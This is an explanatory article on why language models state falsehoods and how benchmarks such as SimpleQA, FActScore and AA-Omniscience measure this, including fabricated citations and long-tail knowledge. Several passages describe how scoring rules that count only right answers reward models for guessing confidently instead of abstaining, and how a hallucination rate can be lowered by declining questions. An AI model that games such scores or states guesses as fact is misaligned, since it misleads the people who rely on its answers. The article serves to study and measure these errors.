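# False statements of fact by text-generating models: explaining, measuring and reducing them

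## How a text generator writes a sentence, and when that sentence is false

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes after the words already there. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some of the sentences they write are false, meaning that they contradict established facts, but read like any other sentence. A model may make up a birthday for a living person, or write that they committed a crime when they didn't. Researchers usually call such output a "hallucination". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, most experts agree that current systems cannot generate text free of false statements "with very high reliability".

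OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical case. Researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of a member of the team, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. The research paper that the page announces, which has the same title, identifies the chatbot as DeepSeek-V3, queried in May 2025. The team also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A wrong date looks just like a right one because of how the program builds a sentence.

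### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple procedure called sampling then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write in this form, with x for the prompt and y for an answer of m tokens:

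P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor in that product measures how well a token continues the text, not whether the resulting statement is true. Truth affects the factors indirectly, through what people have written. People have written "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" far more often than anything else, so the true continuation is also the likely one.

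No such mass of text exists for most people who have ever lived. The table below compares Curie with Halina Borek, an imaginary village schoolteacher born in Radom, using invented numbers. It treats each city as one token and leaves out every other continuation.

| Next token | "Marie Curie was born in …" | "Halina Borek was born in …" |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Kraków | 0.01 | 0.30 |
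| Łódź | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Radom | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If sampling follows these probabilities, the sentence about Curie is true 95 times in 100 and the sentence about Borek 8 times in 100. The most likely outputs, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Halina Borek was born in Warsaw", have the same form. Both are grammatical and name a plausible Polish city. The output doesn't show that "Warsaw" had a probability of 0.95 for Curie and 0.40 for Borek, because the program prints only the chosen token.

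Developers can change how random the sampling is with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, "Warsaw" rises from 0.40 to about 0.54 in Borek's column, and the true answer, "Radom", falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. As T approaches zero, the program picks "Warsaw" every time. A low temperature helps with Curie, where the right token already has the highest probability, but with Borek it only makes the model repeat the same false statement more consistently.

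The chosen token also becomes part of the input for the next step. Once the model has written "Warsaw", a school or parish in Warsaw becomes a more likely continuation than one in Radom. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe this as a tendency to "snowball", in which the model elaborates on a flawed premise and the text stays coherent around it. An admission of ignorance has to come early, because after the words "was born in", almost every fluent continuation is a place.

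### Where the probabilities come from

The first training stage, pretraining, sets most of these probabilities. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) to improve its predictions of the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As OpenAI points out, nobody labels the statements in this text "true" or "false", so the model gets examples of fluent language with nothing to mark which statements are false.

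This explains why a model that almost never misspells a word will get a birthday wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur in every document, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, so unless the training text contained a date often enough for the weights to retain it, the model has only the general distribution of dates to draw on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues mathematically that the training objective would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

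Pretraining yields a "base model", which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, for tasks like mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Post-training could in principle remove many false statements, but it removes only some of them. One reason is that tests which count only right answers reward guessing over admitting ignorance (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

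Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model wrote out and rejected "pencil" and "candle" before answering "coffee bean". Reasoning models still generate text by next-token generation. The intermediate steps give them more text to condition on, but cannot supply Halina Borek's birthplace if the weights hold no trace of it.

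### Stored knowledge, abstention and calibration

A model's stored knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone. The term is loose, because the weights contain no readable list of facts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider cannot verify whether a model possesses a given piece of knowledge, so they use a behavioural test in which the knowledge counts as accessible if some rewording of the question, with no added hints, produces the right answer. A model can have stored knowledge in this sense and still fail to produce it when asked. Similarly, many people who know that the ark was Noah's answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

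A model that lacks the fact can abstain by declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". A question with a single right answer has three possible outcomes: a correct answer, an error and an abstention. An abstention may disappoint the user, but it is not a false statement. Hedged answers such as "I am not sure, but maybe Warsaw" are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions, because readers can tell from the wording that they should check the answer.

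Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives its top city a probability of 0.40 for each of 1,000 obscure schoolteachers. It is well calibrated on these questions if the top city is correct for about 400 of them. If it always prints its top city, about 600 of its sentences will be false, even though it is well calibrated. Good calibration reduces false statements only when the probabilities are used, for example in a rule that the model abstains below 0.75. A model's wording can also express confidence ("certainly", "possibly"), but may not match its internal probabilities.

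A model does not have to be large to abstain when it should. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

A model often has documents in its input to work from, as well as its weights. A user may paste in a report and ask for a summary, or the software around the model may fetch web pages and add them to the input. A generated sentence can then misstate the document, the facts about the world, or both.

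*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true sentence that is unfaithful to the supplied text. The text states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model writes 1998, which is the correct year. If the model had written 2001, the sentence would have been faithful but false. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it names the real location but answers the question incorrectly.

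Anyone trying to explain a false sentence should first check the model's input. If a document in the input already contained the error, the model copied it. If the document had the fact right, the model misread or ignored it. The explanation has to rest on the model's stored knowledge alone only when the input contained no relevant document.

### Early studies: translation, summaries, chat

Researchers first studied the problem in systems that always had a source text, so they measured faithfulness to that text. In machine translation, neural networks produced much more fluent output than the statistical methods they replaced, which made a wrong translation more likely to mislead, as the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) observes. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed that particular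 kinds of noise in the training text could produce translations unrelated to the original sentence, and others that repeated a phrase over and over. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) added a collection of 3,415 annotated translations and a repair method that flags a suspect translation, generates several alternatives and keeps the best. The method raised the share of flagged translations that were correct from 33% to 85%.

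Automatic summaries had similar trouble. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) extracted factual statements from the source sentence and made the summariser attend to them, which cut fake summaries by 80% on a standard collection of news text. The study that did most to distinguish unfaithful summaries from false ones was *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people mark summaries word by word.

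The Google team drew 500 BBC articles at random from the test portion of a collection of 226,711, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote the article. Four systems summarised the same 500 articles. Three (PtGen, TConvS2S and TranS2S) were trained only on the BBC collection, while BertS2S started from a network pretrained on a large body of general text. Including the journalists' summaries, there were 2,500 article-summary pairs. Three trained annotators judged each pair and marked any words in the summary that the article did not support. They called an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresented something in the article, and extrinsic if it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

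Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the unfaithful machine summaries were nonetheless true. All figures in the table are percentages of 500 summaries.

| Writer of the summary | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful but true | With an intrinsic error | With an extrinsic addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 24.7 | 75.3 | 2.6 | 19.9 | 63.3 |
| TConvS2S | 21.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 | 17.7 | 71.5 |
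| TranS2S | 20.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 19.1 | 68.1 |
| BertS2S | 26.9 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 64.1 |
| BBC journalists | 23.1 | 76.9 | not checked | 7.4 | 73.1 |

In the bottom row, the journalists "hallucinated" in 76.9% of their summaries by this measure, a higher rate than two of the machines. They added background knowledge that the article left out, and Maynez and colleagues presumed their sentences to be factual. The machines learned from thousands of such sentences to add unsupported detail, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. Of the BertS2S summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful and only 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The second figure was 2.6% for PtGen, which was not pretrained. Pretraining therefore helped, but most of the additions were still wrong.

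A single sentence could contain both true and false additions. A fifth system, which the team dropped from the human study because of its poor automatic scores, wrote about "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct, but the article did not mention it. The same sentence named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist; the article was about Zac Goldsmith.

These rates come from small systems from 2020 or earlier and don't show how often current models err. The task was also unusual, because the model had to summarize an entire article in one sentence and the training examples themselves strayed from the source. The finding that unfaithful sentences are not necessarily false still holds, so counting them does not measure how many sentences are false.

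The problem then appeared in chat systems. A user who asks a chatbot about a person usually supplies no document, so the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the system could make confident statements that were untrue. The general public encountered the same behaviour after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

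### The word "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning. In psychiatry, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), it is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. In translation and summarisation, it meant text unfaithful to a source. OpenAI now uses it for plausible but false statements. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent usage. Kim and colleagues found much the same when they audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

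Other critics object to the metaphor itself, because a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false accounts with which some patients fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that the word avoids suggesting sensory experience and is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, though it is still a human analogy from psychiatry. The word also fits some errors better than others. Kim and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers that persist however the question is reworded, where the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it.

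Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a model produces falsehoods by the same process that yields its true sentences. This fairly describes next-token prediction, and the Curie and Borek examples in the table above. The term fits post-training less well, because developers reward correct answers on some tasks at that stage. It also implies a human attitude, indifference to truth, and it is doubtful that a model has any attitudes.

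The definition a researcher chooses matters more than the word, because it determines what the researcher counts. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo instead of Paris. This is a hallucination by OpenAI's definition. Bang and colleagues say it is not, because the answer, though false, agrees with the training data.

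## Counting false statements and reading the published rates

Researchers who agree on what a false statement is can still report very different rates for the same model, because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. The wrong answers are 30% of all the questions (the error rate), 43% of the 70 it answered, and 50% of the 60 it did not get right. Published tests use all three figures.

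### Short questions

The simpler method is to ask for one fact at a time. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single right answer such as a name or a date. A second language model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's PersonQA uses a similar format for facts about people.

SimpleQA ranks models by the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions (40% in the example above) and correct answers among those attempted (57%). The mean is 47% here. It stays low if either share is low, so a model cannot score well by answering only the one question it is sure of. Guessing can still raise the score, however. With c correct and i incorrect answers out of N questions, the mean equals 2c / (N + c + i), and an extra guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being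 right is more than half the current score. A model at 47% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 24% chance of being right. SimpleQA also suggests subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which a later test did.

### Long texts, claim by claim

A model-written biography contains dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single true-or-false grade does not suit it. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the text into "atomic" claims that each hold one piece of information. A person or a program then checks each claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, since replaced, scored 58%.

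The sentence "Halina Borek was a Polish schoolteacher who was born in Warsaw", about the imaginary teacher from Radom, makes three claims, two of which are true. FActScore would give it 67% against a complete reference, although the sentence as a whole is false. Against a Wikipedia article that mentioned only her profession, it would score 33%, because FActScore treats claims that the reference omits the same as claims that it contradicts. FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so an invented criminal conviction lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name.

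Even when the error rate per claim is low, a large share of texts can contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a biography of 30 claims has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of containing at least one false claim. In practice one error tends to lead to others, so the same number of errors would fall in fewer biographies, but the share of biographies with an error is still much higher than the share of claims that are false. More recent tests such as HalluHard check conversations of several turns claim by claim.

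### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, which the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, is a test of short questions with a penalty for wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

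The questions are hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answers, so the resulting rates don't measure the share of false statements in everyday use. The model under test has no documents or search tool and must rely on its stored knowledge. It is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A grading model then sorts each answer into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that only expresses uncertainty counts as not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance but adds two possible names also counts as not attempted, which matches how Kim and colleagues treat hedged answers.

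Let c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score (the "Omniscience Index") = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A guess with probability q of being right changes the total by q − (1 − q) on average, so guessing raises the expected total only if q is above one half. A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, in which case guessing would raise the expected total if q were above one third.

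The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. A model can lower it by abstaining more often, without learning anything.

### Grading errors and answers that change

Because a language model does the grading, some grades will be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the three other models they tried. Their grading instructions are not entirely consistent. In their examples, they accept "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres and "100.2 million" for a reference answer of "100 million", but give "28.1 million" only partial credit when the reference is 28 million.

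Grading errors matter most for models that are seldom wrong. Suppose a model gets 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and the grader marks 2% of the right answers as wrong. The measured share of wrong answers then rises from 5% to about 6.2%, an increase of almost a quarter. Repeating the test does not remove an error that the grader makes every time. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that the net score hardly changed, but this shows only that the procedure is stable. Changing the grader alone can change the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its broader Intelligence Index in August, scores on the updated tests rose slightly.

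The reference answers can also be wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were defective, for example because they were ambiguous or sources conflicted. On such a test, a difference between 96% and 98% correct is little evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

Other reference answers are correct when written but wrong a year later. SimpleQA tries to avoid such questions. AA-Omniscience's question-writing program adds missing details where it can, such as a software version. It turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A model whose training data end before an event still cannot know about it. Jackson and colleagues consider it fair to reward recent knowledge, and fewer than 2% of their questions had answers that first became available in 2025. Anyone examining a false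 statement should therefore check whether it used to be true, as the Tokyo answer in Bang and colleagues' Olympics example was.

### Two models on the same questions

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. Each model answers the new version's 3,000 questions once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On 1 November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 third, with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

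The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable 5.1 got 68% correct and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. It failed to give a fully correct answer on 32%, so its hallucination rate is 22 / 32, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are its net score, S = 0.54, and its hallucination rate, H = 0.11, both written here as fractions. If A is accuracy, then S = A − H(1 − A), so A = (S + H) / (1 + H) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59% correct. The wrong answers are 11% of the remaining 41%, or about 5% of all questions.

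| Out of 3,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 2,040 (68%) | about 1,760 (59%) |
| Incorrect | about 660 (22%) | about 140 (5%) |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 300 (10%) | about 1,100 (37%) |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | about 24% | about 7% |

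About a quarter of Fable 5.1's definite answers to very hard questions were wrong, though a reader who sees its "hallucination rate" of 69% may conclude that it makes things up in most of its answers. Even so, it produced nearly five times as many false statements as Gemini 4 Carbon on the same questions.

Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Fable 5.1 gave about 280 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 520 more incorrect ones. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly ahead. If it cancels only half of one, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, the two score almost the same, about 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably choose Fable 5.1.

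Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Small differences in net score deserve little attention. If we treat the 3,000 questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of Fable 5.1's score is about 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place with 48, is only two points ahead of Fable 5.1.

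### What changed in a year

At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8. By 24 April 2026 the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had reached 33, and on 5 September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a model at 44. The table's scores for all three dates are from version 1, which has 6,000 questions.

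| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |

Much of the gain came from more correct answers rather than fewer false statements. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in 2025, was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and, with a net score of 43, wrong on about 24%. The share of correct answers had nearly doubled, while the share of wrong ones had fallen by less than a quarter. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, but its net score was only 20, so it was wrong on about 37%.

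The hallucination rates in the right-hand column are the figures most likely to mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku led that column in 2025 with an accuracy of just 16%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, close to Fable 5.1's 24% in September 2026, yet its hallucination rate was 26% and Fable 5.1's was about 73%. Haiku's denominator was larger because there were far more questions that it could not answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, reached 1%. A model can do so only by almost never giving a wrong answer, which is easy if it nearly always declines.

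The November 2026 scores are from version 1.1 and can't be compared directly with those in this table. Version 1.1 left out saturated questions, which no longer separated the models, and most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Subtracting a constant would not correct for the change, because Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 is therefore not a ten-point improvement on GPT-6 Astra's 44.

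### Invented references

Rates also vary with the kind of statement. Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in all six domains. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and science. References to publications that do not exist have been measured for longer than most kinds of false statement, partly because they are easy to check.

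Early chatbots often fabricated references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) describes a test on 11 reviews of research on the shoulder's rotator cuff. It counted a reference as hallucinated if two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of 139 references (40%), GPT-4 34 of 119 (29%) and Google's Bard 95 of 104 (91%). The rate for GPT-3.5 is lower than in the earlier study, and the rate for GPT-4 is higher. The two studies used different subjects, prompts and definitions, so neither pair of figures can serve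 as the rate for these models.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-examined this result as part of a larger project at Stanford University. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over time and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

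Fabricated citations are among the expired findings. Given the same prompts that Walters and Wilder used, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Queen and Zou add that some models still do, and that a finding can expire even though the effect remains strong in individual models. If they measured the effect as the plain share of fake citations, the threshold for expiry would be a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so an expired finding does not imply a rate near zero. Two related problems, false statements about niche subjects and invented names of software packages, have weakened but not expired. A model that has stopped inventing references may therefore still be unreliable about an obscure person.

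How often a model invents references also depends on what users ask for. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. In 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request references, the models gave no formal citations, so every fabricated one followed an explicit request. The paper concludes that the problem is "induced, not intrinsic". This goes a little too far, because a model that cites nothing has no opportunity to cite something false, and so those 3,030 responses show only when models write references.

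### From the chatbot to the published paper

Fake references in scientific papers have become more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, and a second search with cleaner titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They searched for the rest in Google Scholar. Some real works still failed to match because their formatting was garbled or no database listed them. The rate of such failures was roughly constant from year to year until late 2022, so they used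 it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references are fake but does not identify which ones.

| Collection | Estimated hallucinated references, August 2025 (share of all references) |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. These references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few references from a chatbot without checking them, and that wholly machine-made papers account for little of the increase.

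The evidence that language models are responsible is indirect but fairly strong. The excess appeared after ChatGPT's release, and it is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review.

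A second study, by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell from this increase how common fabricated references are. The PubMed Central figure, about 1 reference in 370, gives a better idea of the scale.

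Two differences between the studies could explain why these results seem to conflict with Queen and Zou's. First, Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and many of the papers must have relied on models older than the ones that now seldom invent references. Second, Queen and Zou divide by the references that a model wrote, while Zhao and colleagues divide by all references in a paper, most of which presumably came from people. If a model supplied one reference in ten and invented 4% of those, and nobody checked, the published rate would be 0.4%, about the level on arXiv. Calculating either rate from the other therefore requires knowing what share of the references models supplied and how many of the invented ones people removed before publication.

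Fake references may also become harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works that have an entry in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented title would pass as real if enough authors copied it. The method also misses citations of real works that do not support the claim, an error they believe is more common.

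## Cause: the model saw the fact too rarely, or learned it wrong

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe web text as long-tailed, meaning that most of the knowledge in it appears infrequently. Some facts, called singletons, appear exactly once in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that are singletons. Accuracy falls as facts become rarer, and several teams have measured how steeply.

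### From famous to obscure

Birthdays suit this measurement because nobody can work one out from a name. For *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues took names and birth dates from a collection of Wikipedia biographies and counted how often each name occurred in a 3.6-billion-word sample of web text. They chose 100 names from each of four frequency bands: 2,000 mentions or more, 200 to 1,999, 20 to 199, and 5 to 19. All four bands had the same 100 birth dates, so no band had easier dates than another. They also excluded names shared by several people on Wikipedia, so mix-ups between namesakes are unlikely.

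GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the names in the top band and 23% in the bottom one. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 9%. GPT-4 got the date right for the singer Carrie Underwood, but for Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960, it answered 16 November 1960, which has the right year but the wrong month and day. Wikipedia lists all of these birthdays, so the models had probably seen the dates they got wrong in training, but too few times to learn them.

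In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) came closer to counting the fact itself than McCoy and colleagues, who counted names rather than statements of the birthday. They used software to identify the people, places and things in each document in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), correctly answered about 25% of questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

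A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating where he was born. The team read 300 of the documents they had counted, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten documents includes about three that give the answer.

Human accuracy suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder, because people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, and having less text overall may account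 for part of the drop. Training a third model with a random 30% of the text removed would have shown how much.

When the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence, appear together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mention only one of them no longer predicts whether the model answers correctly. What matters is how often the training data contains the fact, not how often it mentions the person. A model may have trained on thousands of pages about a novelist but seen almost nothing about where the novelist went to primary school.

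Few readers can search a developer's training data, so a public proxy for how often a subject appears there is useful. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects.

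Some of the right answers were probably guesses. Models answered questions about a subject's country accurately whether or not the subject was popular, because a name often indicates nationality. When asked for a colour, models often answered "red". So a correct nationality for an obscure person is poor evidence that the model will get the person's birthday right.

This problem is hard to see in many question collections, because their questions are mostly about well-documented subjects. TriviaQA's questions, for example, often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. A user who asks about a local politician or a minor illness should expect less accurate answers than the published score suggests.

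### How a fact gets into the weights

It is hard to study how a model learns a fact from web text, because nobody can be sure how often, or in what form, the fact occurs there. Some researchers therefore use facts about invented people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and gave each person a six-sentence biography. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained a small model from scratch on only these biographies, showing it each one 540 times, until it could complete them almost perfectly. Then they taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

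The model got 9.7% of the answers right. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used five biographies of each person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at successive points in the biography. When the model had been trained on single biographies, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until it reached the word directly before the employer's name. The model had connected the employer to the preceding text (born on this date, studied at that university, therefore works at Meta) rather than to Anya. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read nearly all the facts as soon as Anya's name was complete.

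So a model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to give it when asked directly. If this carries over to web text, a model may learn less from fifty copies of one press release than from five independent articles. Real models do better than the 9.7% suggests because some people have many varied biographies online. In the experiment, varied biographies for some people also improved the answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training also raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with single biographies.

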